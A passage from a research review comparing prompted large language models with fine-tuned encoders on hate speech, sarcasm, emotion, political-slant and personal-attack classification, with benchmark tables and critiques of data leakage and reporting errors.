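| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
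| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.8 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 87.5 | 69.9 | 48.0 | 73.1 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 88.4 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.2 | 72.2 | 78.9 | 80.6 |
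| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.0 | 55.2 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 73.6 |

Most of the LLMs beat most of the encoders on average, but the ranking varies by benchmark. All six commercial LLMs did better than every encoder on HateBenchSet and HateXplain, but both versions of Detoxify beat all six LLMs on MHS.

Newer or larger LLMs were not consistently better. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, had the highest average. Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored about two points below Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost eight points below the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. (Zhang and colleagues' text gives the range for commercial models as 77.1 to 80.8, but their table lists 73.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.) Size does matter among small models. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.7, while the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 averaged 47.9 and 34.2.

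Gemini 2.5 Pro's low F1 probably reflects reluctance to flag posts more than poor understanding. Its average accuracy was only 1.4 points below Flash's. Accuracy gives credit for leaving harmless posts unflagged, but F1 on the hate class does not, so a model that rarely flags anything can have high accuracy and low F1. The same reluctance would also explain why Pro did best on HateXplain, where other LLMs flag too much. In a separate run on that data set, GPT-4o-mini caught 98% of the hateful posts, but 38% of its flags were wrong. A model that flags less scores higher on HateXplain and lower on MHS, and its average score mostly depends on how well its threshold for flagging matches the four sets of labels.

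### How far these scores can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues removed all posts labelled offensive but not hateful, which shrank the Davidson data from about 24,800 tweets to 5,593 and raised the hateful share from around 5% to around a quarter. This left the much easier task of separating hate from ordinary tweets. Iqbal and colleagues kept HateXplain's offensive posts as a third class, and the best zero-shot model they tested reached a macro-F1 of only 0.514, though this measure is not directly comparable with the one Zhang and colleagues used.

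Removing these posts also lets a weak detector get a respectable F1 score. About 43% of the remaining HateXplain posts are hateful, so a detector that flagged every post would score 60. The two versions of Detoxify scored less than four points higher.

Cardiff-RoBERTa's 90.8 on the Davidson tweets, the highest score in the table, is not a cross-dataset result. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) report that they built the model using 13 data sets, including Davidson's, from which they also left out the offensive tweets. They used about 4,360 of the remaining tweets for training and validation and held back only 1,091 for testing. If Zhang and colleagues tested on all 5,593 tweets, as they report, the developers had already used more than three quarters of them to build the model.

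Zhang and colleagues trained Cardiff-RoBERTa further on their own collection of computer-written posts. Its score on HateBenchSet rose from 82.7 to 87.1, but its score on Davidson fell from 90.8 to 84.6, as one would expect if part of the original Davidson score came from familiarity with that data set.

The 13 data sets also included HateXplain and MHS, though Antypas and Camacho-Collados used only the posts from Twitter. HateBenchSet is therefore the only one of the four benchmarks that was entirely new to Cardiff-RoBERTa, and the six commercial LLMs scored 4 to 7 points higher on it. The LLMs may have seen some of the public benchmarks during pre-training, so their scores may be inflated too.

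Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, found a smaller gap on the same 7,838 texts. GPT-5-mini, prompted to label them, had an F1 of 0.865. TweetHate, a small trained encoder, had 0.864 in the original HateBench study and 0.844 when Becker and colleagues ran it again. They gave TweetHate an advantage by choosing the threshold for each classifier that gave the highest F1 on the test texts, while GPT-5-mini gave only a label and had no threshold to adjust. GPT-5-mini found more of the hate than TweetHate did in the original study (92% against 81%), but with lower precision (0.82 against 0.89).

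HateBenchSet gives the cleanest comparison between LLMs and Cardiff-RoBERTa, but its LLM-written posts are also the least like real social media posts. Every classifier for which Becker and colleagues report both results did worse on the human-written MHS comments than on most of the LLM-written text, and TweetHate's F1 on MHS was only 0.66. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the commercial LLMs score 19 to 39 points lower on MHS than on HateBenchSet.

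A better-trained encoder can close most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, with 184 million parameters, only on their computer-written posts. It averaged 77.5 over the four benchmarks, about one point below Claude Opus 4.6 and three below Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training labels came from a vote among six detectors, four of which were prompted LLMs, so the encoder learned largely from LLM judgments. Its score suggests that a small network can apply an LLM's criteria for hate speech nearly as well as the LLM can.

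### Why a classifier loses accuracy on new posts

Before LLMs were in common use, researchers had already noticed that classifiers do worse on data sets they were not trained on. In 2018, Karan and Šnajder trained simple classifiers on nine data sets of abusive language and tested each on the other eight. F1 fell by 50%, according to *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

A new data set can differ from the training data in topic, platform and label rules, so accidental patterns that a classifier learned from its training posts may not hold. If researchers collected the training posts by searching for slurs, for example, those posts include few ordinary conversations in which friends swear at each other. Antypas and Camacho-Collados found that a classifier trained only on HateXplain labeled a birthday greeting with two affectionate swear words as sexism. The same encoder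 trained on all 13 data sets classified it correctly.

A new topic can reduce accuracy even more. One of their test sets consists of tweets about East Asians during the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly all of them labelled as prejudiced. For each kind of encoder, they picked the training set that gave the best average score across all the tests. None of the resulting classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 20 on the pandemic tweets, which means the classifiers missed most of the hate.

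Classifiers also do badly on a familiar topic when the sampling and label rules change. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets, on one data set about sexism. It scored 87 on held-out tweets from that data set but only 52 on a second Twitter data set, also mainly about sexism. The platform and subject were the same, so the drop must come from the choice of tweets, the period or how annotators defined sexism.

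Even studies that use the same annotations can follow different labeling rules. Zhang and colleagues delete HateXplain's offensive posts, whereas *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts them as hateful. A classifier trained under the second rule will probably flag crude insults that name no group. Under a narrower rule, those flags would count as errors no matter how well the classifier understood the posts.

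In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this dependence on one team's labels. They had an LLM answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile towards that group. They then trained a small decision tree to turn the ten answers into a label. The tree can learn, for instance, how a team of annotators weighs threats against stereotypes, but its only input is the ten answers, so it can't learn to react to a particular hashtag. Fine-tuned models usually scored higher on the data set used for training, but the checklist method lost less accuracy on other data sets. With some training sets, it matched or beat the fine-tuned models on those other data sets.

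However, fine-tuning does not always harm performance on new data. HIPPO still averaged six points more than its untrained base model when Edman and colleagues left the data set being tested out of training. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports a similar benefit for implicit hate with embedding models, which turn text into numbers for a classifier to use. Larger models did better on unseen data sets. For NV-Embed, a large model, training only a simple classifier on top instead of fine-tuning the whole model lowered its score by less than 2 points on the original data set but by up to 7 on others. Fine-tuning the whole model had evidently taught it something general about implicit hate.

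The near-perfect cross-dataset scores that Nasir and colleagues reported are not credible for a task on which people often disagree. They used LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, two open models from 2023, to turn posts into numbers, and trained a small classifier on 2,000 posts from one data set at a time. The best combinations had an F1 of at least 0.95 on every other data set, and often above 0.99. But the fine-tuned versions of both LLMs had already been trained on 1,000 posts from each of the nine data sets, so tests of those versions were not truly cross-dataset. Nasir and colleagues acknowledge concerns about overlap between training and test posts. They also failed to reproduce their own results three months later, after software updates.

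### Hate about new topics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether prompted LLMs are the better choice for topics that arise after a classifier's training. They used New-Wave Hate, a benchmark covering six topics from recent years. The table gives F1 for three commercial LLMs and two encoders.

| Detector | Anti-Asian | Russia–Ukraine | Ageism | Masks | Vaccines | Capitol riot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
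| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 69.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 40.8 | 29.8 | 34.5 | 27.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 82.8 | 74.0 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 2.5 | 53.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.0 | 71.8 | 40.0 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 76.7 | 60.1 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 61.1 |

GPT-4o-mini came first overall, but both encoders beat the other two LLMs here, as well as Claude Sonnet 4 (55.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (57.5). The LLMs did well on hate against Asians and on the war in Ukraine, where the targets are ethnic or national groups, but far worse on the other four topics. Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt defines hate speech by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and origin, and does not mention age, masks, vaccination or politics. If they used the same prompt for this test, an LLM that followed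 it closely would have labelled most hateful posts on those subjects as not hateful, and each would have counted as an error.

Zhang and colleagues also attribute the low scores to missed hate speech, since almost all the LLMs' answers were valid. But the figures they give in support can't be right. They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 1% to 5% of the hate speech on these four topics, but its F1 scores there range from 28 to 42, and F1 cannot exceed twice the recall.

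Fine-tuning on 540 computer-written posts about the six topics was enough to teach models the wider definition. It raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's score from 61.1 to 72.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.0 to 76.7, both above GPT-4o-mini's.

### From one language to another

*When Does Hate Transfer?* reports the largest test of how well a model trained to detect hate speech in one language detects it in another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on hate speech data in 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. Where there was enough data, they selected posts so that half were hateful, which means random guessing would score about 50.

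When tested on the language they were trained on, the fine-tuned models had macro-F1 scores from 75 in Korean and Chinese to 96 in English, and they beat zero-shot GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in every language. Scores dropped sharply when the test language was different. The model trained on English scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, compared with 94, 90 and 90 for models trained on those languages. Some models scored worse than chance on another language, such as the one trained on Chinese, which scored 38 on Arabic.

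Training on one language helped more with related languages. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, as high as the one trained on Hindi. Persian had only about 2,000 training posts, and the models trained on Arabic and Indonesian beat the Persian one on it. Pooling all 14 languages raised the German score from 90 to 94 but lowered the Persian score from 80 to 64. Pooling only languages that had transferred well to each other raised German to 95 and Persian to 83. These groups were chosen using results on the same data, so the gains may be somewhat smaller in a new language.

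The losses partly reflect differences between data sets, because most of the languages have their own, with different topics and annotators. The English, French, Spanish and German posts all come from the same published compilation, which may be one reason training transfers fairly well between these four languages. Training an LLM on English can even make it worse in other languages, as HIPPO's results showed.

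### Real posts and functional tests

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in eight non-English languages. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, mDeBERTa and XLM-T, and prompted four open LLMs released between 2022 and 2024. The strongest of the four LLMs were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

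They used two kinds of test. The first consisted mainly of real tweets from the same data set as the encoders' training posts, but held out from training. The second was HateCheck, in the versions its creators later produced in other languages. HateCheck is a functional test, meaning that each of its short posts tests a single ability, such as understanding a negation. The table gives macro-F1 for the better encoder and the best prompted LLM.

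| Language | Hateful share of data set | Encoder, real posts | LLM, real posts | Encoder, HateCheck | LLM, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 11.0% | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
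| German | 42.4% | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | – | 92.7 | 81.8 | – | – |

The encoders scored 3 to 14 points higher than the LLMs on real posts in five of the eight languages. The LLMs led by less than one point in Portuguese and Arabic. In French the LLM led by four points, but neither system was very useful, since a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 47.

On HateCheck, the LLMs scored 15 to 58 points higher than the encoders in all seven languages. Ghorbanpour and colleagues see this as a sign that LLMs generalise better in controlled tests. This is probably true, but the real posts also came from data sets the encoders were trained on, while HateCheck did not. The results therefore fit the pattern in English, where fine-tuned models lead on the data set they were trained on and lose that lead on others.

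The encoders with the worst HateCheck scores must have flagged almost nothing. Roughly 70% of HateCheck's posts are hateful, so a detector that labelled every post harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 24, and the Hindi, Arabic and French encoders scored between 24.9 and 26.6. These three had trained on the data sets with the smallest shares of hate, between 11% and 22.5%. The German encoder, which did best, had trained on the data set with the largest share. That data set was also adversarial, meaning that people had deliberately made its posts hard to classify. Much of the LLMs' advantage may therefore come from the encoders having learned to flag too few posts, which a lower threshold or a more balanced training set could partly correct.

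HateCheck exposes this sort of weakness well, but its scores don't predict accuracy on real posts. Each of its posts makes one clear point, and none depends on a news story, an earlier message or local slang. In Spanish, the best LLM scored 87.4 on HateCheck and 68.9 on real tweets.

The LLM scores on both tests are somewhat optimistic for models of that size, because they come from the best of many prompts in each language. Someone labelling posts in a new language would have to find that prompt first. But all four LLMs were small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might do better with an ordinary prompt.

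Ghorbanpour and colleagues also varied the number of training posts for three of the languages in which the encoders did better. The encoders matched the prompted LLMs after training on about 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German.

### Posts that mix Hindi and English

Many people in India mix Hindi and English in one sentence (code-mixing) or write Hindi in Latin letters. Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, argue that LLMs outperform BERT-type models on posts written in these ways and on hate speech more generally. They collected 11,725 posts from Koo, an Indian microblogging platform, into a data set called IndoHateMix. They also tested on HateXplain, without the posts labelled offensive, and on the implicit hate corpus from *Latent Hatred*. The table gives F1 for the main systems.

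| System | HateXplain | Latent Hatred | IndoHateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

This is consistent with the findings of Ghorbanpour and colleagues, because the LLMs that beat mBERT were fine-tuned on the same posts as mBERT. The only prompted LLM, GPT-4o-mini, had a lower F1 than mBERT on all three data sets. Both studies found that training on a data set's own labels usually beats prompting. Singh and colleagues add that an LLM with 8 billion parameters gains more from this training than an older multilingual encoder. They did not test newer encoders such as mDeBERTa, so the LLM's advantage over the best small classifiers may be smaller.

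Some of the encoder results on IndoHateMix contain errors. XLM-RoBERTa has a precision and recall of 0.74 but an F1 of 0.33, which is impossible. mBERT's accuracy of 0.73 is also too low for its precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.77. GPT-4o-mini had higher accuracy than both encoders on this data set, at 0.76. The size of the LLMs' lead on code-mixed posts is therefore uncertain, though the fine-tuned LLMs also did better on the other two data sets.

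GPT-4o-mini had to choose between "Hate" and "Non-Hate" without a definition of either, and IndoHateMix uses an unusually broad definition of hate. For example, its annotators counted mockery of a politician's age and appearance as hate, though most research definitions would treat it as a personal insult. GPT-4o-mini could therefore understand such a post and still give a label that counts as wrong.

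Llama-3.1-8B could learn how the annotators labeled posts from fairly few examples. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned it on a random tenth of the training posts, roughly 800 for IndoHateMix, and report that it still beat mBERT trained on all of them. Llama also transferred better to other data sets. When both models were trained only on HateXplain, Llama's accuracy was about 12% higher than mBERT's in relative terms, averaged over three test sets, though one of these was HateXplain itself.

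## Does the same pattern hold for emotion, sarcasm, political bias and personal attacks?

The pattern mostly holds. When the test posts come from the data set the classifier was trained on, fine-tuned models usually beat prompted LLMs on emotion, sarcasm and slanted news, by margins of one point to more than thirty. The clearest exception is identifying a politician's party from a single tweet, where the right answer is a fact and not an annotator's judgement. GPT-4 did this more accurately than a trained classifier or a panel of political scientists. On personal attacks, GPT models often confuse an attack on a person with an attack on a comment, but the study that found this did not test a classifier.

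### Twenty tasks from the social sciences

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 language models on 25 English benchmarks. The newest was the original GPT-4 from 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Twenty of the benchmarks are classification tasks. For each, they wrote a zero-shot prompt in five wordings, tested it on at most 500 items, and averaged the macro-F1 scores across the wordings. They compared the LLMs with RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned separately for each task. The table shows 12 of the 20 classification tasks.

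| Task | Classes | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Best zero-shot LLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| Misinformation in headlines | 2 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 26.9 |
| Ideology of a sentence | 3 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 2 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| Humour | 2 | 73.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Politeness | 3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Type of implicit hate | 6 | 62.5 | 32.3 | 3.7 |
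| Ideology of a news article | 3 | 85.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Empathy in a reply | 3 | 71.6 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| Sarcasm, simile, metaphor or idiom | 4 | 99.2 | 62.3 | 17.5 |
| Persuasion strategy | 7 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Stance on Donald Trump | 3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that LLMs fail to outperform the best fine-tuned models on classification. In their results, LLMs beat RoBERTa on five of the 19 tasks that have a RoBERTa score, but on three of those five RoBERTa had learned almost nothing. It scored 36.1 on stance, where guessing would score 33.3. On predicting whether an argument would change someone's mind, it scored 33.3, the same as a detector that always gives one answer on balanced data. It also scored below chance on recognising dialect features. The LLMs' advantage on stance may still be real, since GPT-4's 76.0 is also higher than the 67.8 they quote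 for a published stance classifier. The other two wins were by four points on persuasion strategies and by one point on labelling comments by type, such as question, answer or agreement.

Some of the results where LLMs score below fine-tuned classifiers are equally doubtful. GPT-4 scored 26.9 on misinformation, where guessing would score 50, and 3.7 on types of implicit hate, where guessing would score about 17. Because both scores are worse than guessing, the forced multiple-choice format or refusals to answer probably caused part of the failure.

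On emotion, only models from the FLAN family came close to RoBERTa. Their developers had already trained them to follow instructions on a large mixture of tasks, which may have helped. GPT-4, the best of the other models, was 21 points behind RoBERTa. The human labels were also poor. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 posts that every model had got wrong and judged that at least 18 were mislabeled.

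### Slanted news, fake news and harmful tweets

A newer comparison covers ten data sets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven encoders and several open LLMs. They also prompted three of the LLMs: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B. These are small models from 2024 that can each run on a single graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of 2026.

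Hyperpartisan news covers real events with an extreme political slant. Most of the "harmful" tweets here spread misinformation about COVID-19, not hate. The table gives the best F1 for each kind of model, weighted by class size, on seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Fine-tuned encoder | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan articles, English | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.810 |
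| Harmful tweets, English | 0.923 | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| Harmful tweets, Arabic | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.851 |
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian | 0.966 | 0.946 | 0.864 |
| Fake news, English | 0.893 | 0.945 | 0.623 |
| Fake news, Spanish | 0.863 | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Fake news, Portuguese | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.335 |

Fine-tuning did better on all seven, but the Bulgarian scores are a poor measure of skill because only 3% of the Bulgarian test tweets are harmful. A detector that labeled every tweet harmless would score about 0.95.

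The fake news scores for prompted LLMs are harder to believe. Half of the Spanish test articles are fake, yet Mistral-Nemo was right only about 15% of the time with each of the three prompts that contained no examples. Reversed labels would explain this better than unreadable answers would, as with Bucher and Martini's results on anger. Maggini and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, but those would lower recall and leave precision largely intact, and Mistral-Nemo's F1 was as low as its accuracy. If the labels were reversed, Mistral-Nemo was right about 85% of the time, close to the best fine-tuned encoder. The reversal would not have lowered the fine-tuned models' scores, because they learn from training examples labelled the same way.

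Fine-tuned LLMs led encoders most clearly on political leaning, where the task is to label a news text as left, centre or right. The best fine-tuned LLMs scored 0.79 and 0.80 on the two data sets, while the best encoders scored 0.67 and 0.68. The published average of 0.849 for fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo must be an error, because the model's two scores are 0.787 and 0.789. Prompting did far worse, with Llama scoring 0.42 and 0.47 when told to reason step by step. Guessing would score about a third.

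Encoders did better on six of the ten data sets, including both hyperpartisan ones and all three sets of tweets. Maggini and colleagues suggest that encoders detect style well because they use the context on both sides of each word, while LLMs benefit from broader world knowledge. The political results fit this explanation, but the fake news results fit it only partly, since an encoder did better in Spanish, and the encoders' lead on English tweets was just 0.003.

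The researchers favour codebook prompts, which list the criteria for each label. But these prompts worked best on only three of the ten data sets, and they lowered the scores on political leaning.

### Emotion and sarcasm

More recent work on emotion also favours fine-tuning. Meinert and Koufakou (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, compared a Llama model with published results for fine-tuned RoBERTa on a benchmark of several emotion data sets. Llama did consistently worse with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot). Adding a few worked examples made it competitive on several data sets but not all.

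The gap between fine-tuned classifiers and LLMs is often larger in sarcasm detection. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) compared a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, with four prompted open LLMs (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) on headlines that mix Hindi and English. DistilBERT reached 84% accuracy. The best LLM reached 60% zero-shot and 62% few-shot, compared with 50% for random guessing.

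This test favored the classifier. The headlines came from two outlets, the satirical newspaper The Onion and the news site HuffPost, so DistilBERT could succeed by learning each outlet's style. It trained on almost 19,000 English headlines and over 2,000 more in the mixed language. The LLMs had only the word "sarcastic", with no definition, and a reader might reasonably call an Onion headline absurd or satirical instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated the mixed-language headlines from English, and two people who checked a sample found 15% of the translations unsatisfactory. But translation can't explain the whole gap, because the best zero-shot LLM was right on only 69% of the English originals.

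Studies of sarcasm that combine text with images or other media find smaller gaps. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) reports macro-F1 scores of 63.1 and 64.5 on two data sets for Qwen3-Omni-30B, the best of its zero-shot models. Supervised systems scored 70.1 and 73.7. The 70.1 came from a support vector machine, a much older and simpler type of classifier. A 7-billion-parameter LLM trained further on the task outperformed both the larger LLM and the supervised systems.

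*Focus on What You Need* (2026) reports that GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, caught 97% of the sarcasm in one collection of posts with pictures, but 41% of the posts it flagged were not sarcastic. GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of error on HateXplain. After fine-tuning, LLaVA, a small open model, overtook GPT-4V at detecting sarcasm.

### Attacks on a person and attacks on a comment

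In *A Comparison of Human and ChatGPT Classification Performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distinguish attacks on a person from attacks on what the person wrote. "You're a Trump supporter. How much more dimwitted can you get?" is a personal attack, while "The claim in your comment is dimwitted" attacks only the comment. They used 560 comments from YouTube and Twitter in which people objected to something another user had posted. Human annotators had sorted the objections into seven tactics, including these two, physical threats, and telling someone to shut up or leave.

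GPT-4 often labelled insults to a person as attacks on a comment, and made the opposite mistake too. Across four prompts, its F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 for attacks on the person and from 0.14 to 0.41 for attacks on the comment. People could make the distinction, since crowd workers trained to spot attacks on comments agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.76).

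The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When Green and colleagues gave GPT-4 definitions of all seven tactics and asked it to choose one, it found only 8% of the attacks on comments. When they asked about each tactic separately, it found 74%, but only 17% of its flags were right. GPT-4o did even worse on these separate questions. It identified no physical threats, probably because it failed to follow the instructions, since its F1 for physical threats was about 0.9 with the other prompts.

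Part of GPT-4's low recall comes from the design of the test. The annotators assigned 647 labels to 560 comments, so some comments have more than one. Three of the four prompts allowed only one answer per comment, so with those prompts the model had to miss at least 87 labels even if every answer was correct. It also could not see the comment that each person was replying to. A classifier trained on these comments alone would also lack this context. Green and colleagues did not train one, so their results can't show which kind of detector is better at recognising personal attacks.

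### Where GPT-4 beat both classifiers and experts

The strongest evidence for prompting comes from politicians' tweets. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) tested how well the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could guess a US Congress member's party from a single tweet. The test used 500 tweets sent before an election, half from each party. It compared GPT-4 with a BERT model fine-tuned on 10,000 other tweets, a simple word-counting classifier, crowd workers, and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields.

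| Who labelled the tweets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 93.4% |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% |
| Experts, average | 83.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 80.8% |
| Word-counting classifier | 79.2% |

BERT misclassified a tweet that accused Vice President Pence of holding a "superspreader event", but GPT-4 classified it correctly. None of the tweet's words clearly belongs to one party, though a person who knows American politics can easily infer that no Republican would write it. GPT-4 also attributed a tweet about Down Syndrome Awareness Month to a Republican, with the explanation that Republicans sometimes connect the subject with their opposition to abortion. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed a Democrat.

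The correct answer in this test is the politician's actual party. As Törnberg points out, this removes the classifier's usual advantage of having learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. That makes the test fairer to GPT-4 but less like hate speech detection, where the annotators' judgement alone determines the correct answer.

The margin may still exaggerate GPT-4's advantage. The tweets were public years before GPT-4's release, so some may have been in its training data. BERT was barely better than counting words, which suggests a newer encoder would have narrowed the gap. GPT-4 also had the highest accuracy in all ten of the other countries, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The only BERT version the article names is English, which makes it a weak baseline for tweets in Turkish or Polish.

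Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott also found, in a series of pre-registered tests, that few-shot prompting outperformed conventional supervised methods on political science tasks, including sentiment analysis.

### What makes a task easy or hard for a prompted model

Ziems and colleagues found that zero-shot LLMs agreed best with human labels when a task had an objective answer or when its labels had their everyday meaning. Knowledge of politics helps a model recognise a party or a stance. But GPT-4 scored only 51.5 when classifying the ideology of news articles, against RoBERTa's 85.1. On single sentences, the gap narrowed to five points. A model cannot work out from general knowledge alone where a particular data set draws the line between left and centre. A classifier trained on whole articles may also learn to recognise the outlets that published them.

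LLMs also do poorly with categories invented for one project. The empathy task rates how far a reply explores the other person's feelings, on a three-level scale devised for research on mental health support. The best zero-shot LLM scored 35.9, barely above chance, and RoBERTa scored twice that. On implicit hate, GPT-3.5 tended to choose the familiar label "stereotype" where the annotators had chosen a more specialised one, such as "white grievance".

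If unfamiliar categories are the problem, explaining them should help, and *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) reports that it does. Some LLMs matched or outperformed trained political scientists at labelling how policy documents describe the role of fathers when given a full codebook and several examples. The paper compared the LLMs with people, though, so a fine-tuned classifier might have done even better.

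Green and colleagues' results suggest that definitions solve only part of the problem. Replacing the names of the tactics with definitions raised GPT-4's F1 from 0.65 to 0.74 for detecting "space control", which means telling someone to shut up or leave. It lowered F1 from 0.41 to 0.14 for attacks on comments and from 0.70 to 0.55 for personal attacks. A definition explains an odd term like "space control", but the model must still identify the target of an insult.

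People also find expert categories hard to apply. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 students practise for a semester classifying sentences from TED talks as expressing feelings, judging people or evaluating things, but the students still did not agree well with each other. An LLM fine-tuned for the task reached an F1 of 0.77 against one experienced linguist's labels. Møller and Aiello (2025), in *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, compared methods on 23 tasks that require social knowledge and recommend fine-tuning. For prompting, they advise against a simple zero-shot instruction and suggest having an AI system improve the prompt.

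In tests by Ziems and colleagues, LLMs often did poorly at judging how people relate to each other. The best LLMs were close to chance on empathy, on whether an argument would persuade someone and on whether a conversation would turn toxic. They matched RoBERTa at telling questions, answers and agreements apart, which also requires relating one comment to another, but these categories have familiar names and usually leave clear signs in the text. Predicting future toxicity from two opening messages is hard for any system, and RoBERTa scored only 64.6.

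The number of classes matters less than one might expect. Emotion and implicit hate both have six, but the best zero-shot LLM was less than one point behind RoBERTa on emotion and 30 points behind on implicit hate. Humour has only two, and the gap was 12 points. Jev did far better with 18 or 19 intentions than with HateXplain's three labels. GPT5-mini fell further behind when it had to identify the type of sexism as well as detect it, but the types overlap, so unclear boundaries may matter more there than the number of labels.

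## What mistakes do language models make on hateful and merely offensive text?

Language models flag harmless posts that contain words common in hate speech, such as swear words, slurs and the names of minority groups, and they miss hateful posts that are politely worded. Fine-tuned classifiers make both mistakes too. The balance between the two mistakes varies widely, even between models with almost the same F1.

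The table lists the main kinds of post that cause trouble, with invented examples.

| Kind of post | Mild example | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | "The bloody bus is late again" | Flagged |
| Hate without profanity | "Ruritanians are fine, in Ruritania" | Missed |
| Quotation or counter-speech | "Stop calling Ruritanians vermin" | Flagged |
| Remark addressed to someone | "You should read this article too" | Flagged as toxic |
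| Political or identity talk | "The new law affects gay Ruritanians" | Flagged |
| Dialect or reclaimed word | "Love my ruris, see you all tonight" | Flagged |

### Profanity taken for hate

In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much a swear word alone affects the label. They divided HateCheck's English posts into four groups by whether each post was hateful and whether it was profane. They tested four open LLMs (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen3) on the posts, along with Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained for moderation, and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Then they altered the posts in three ways.

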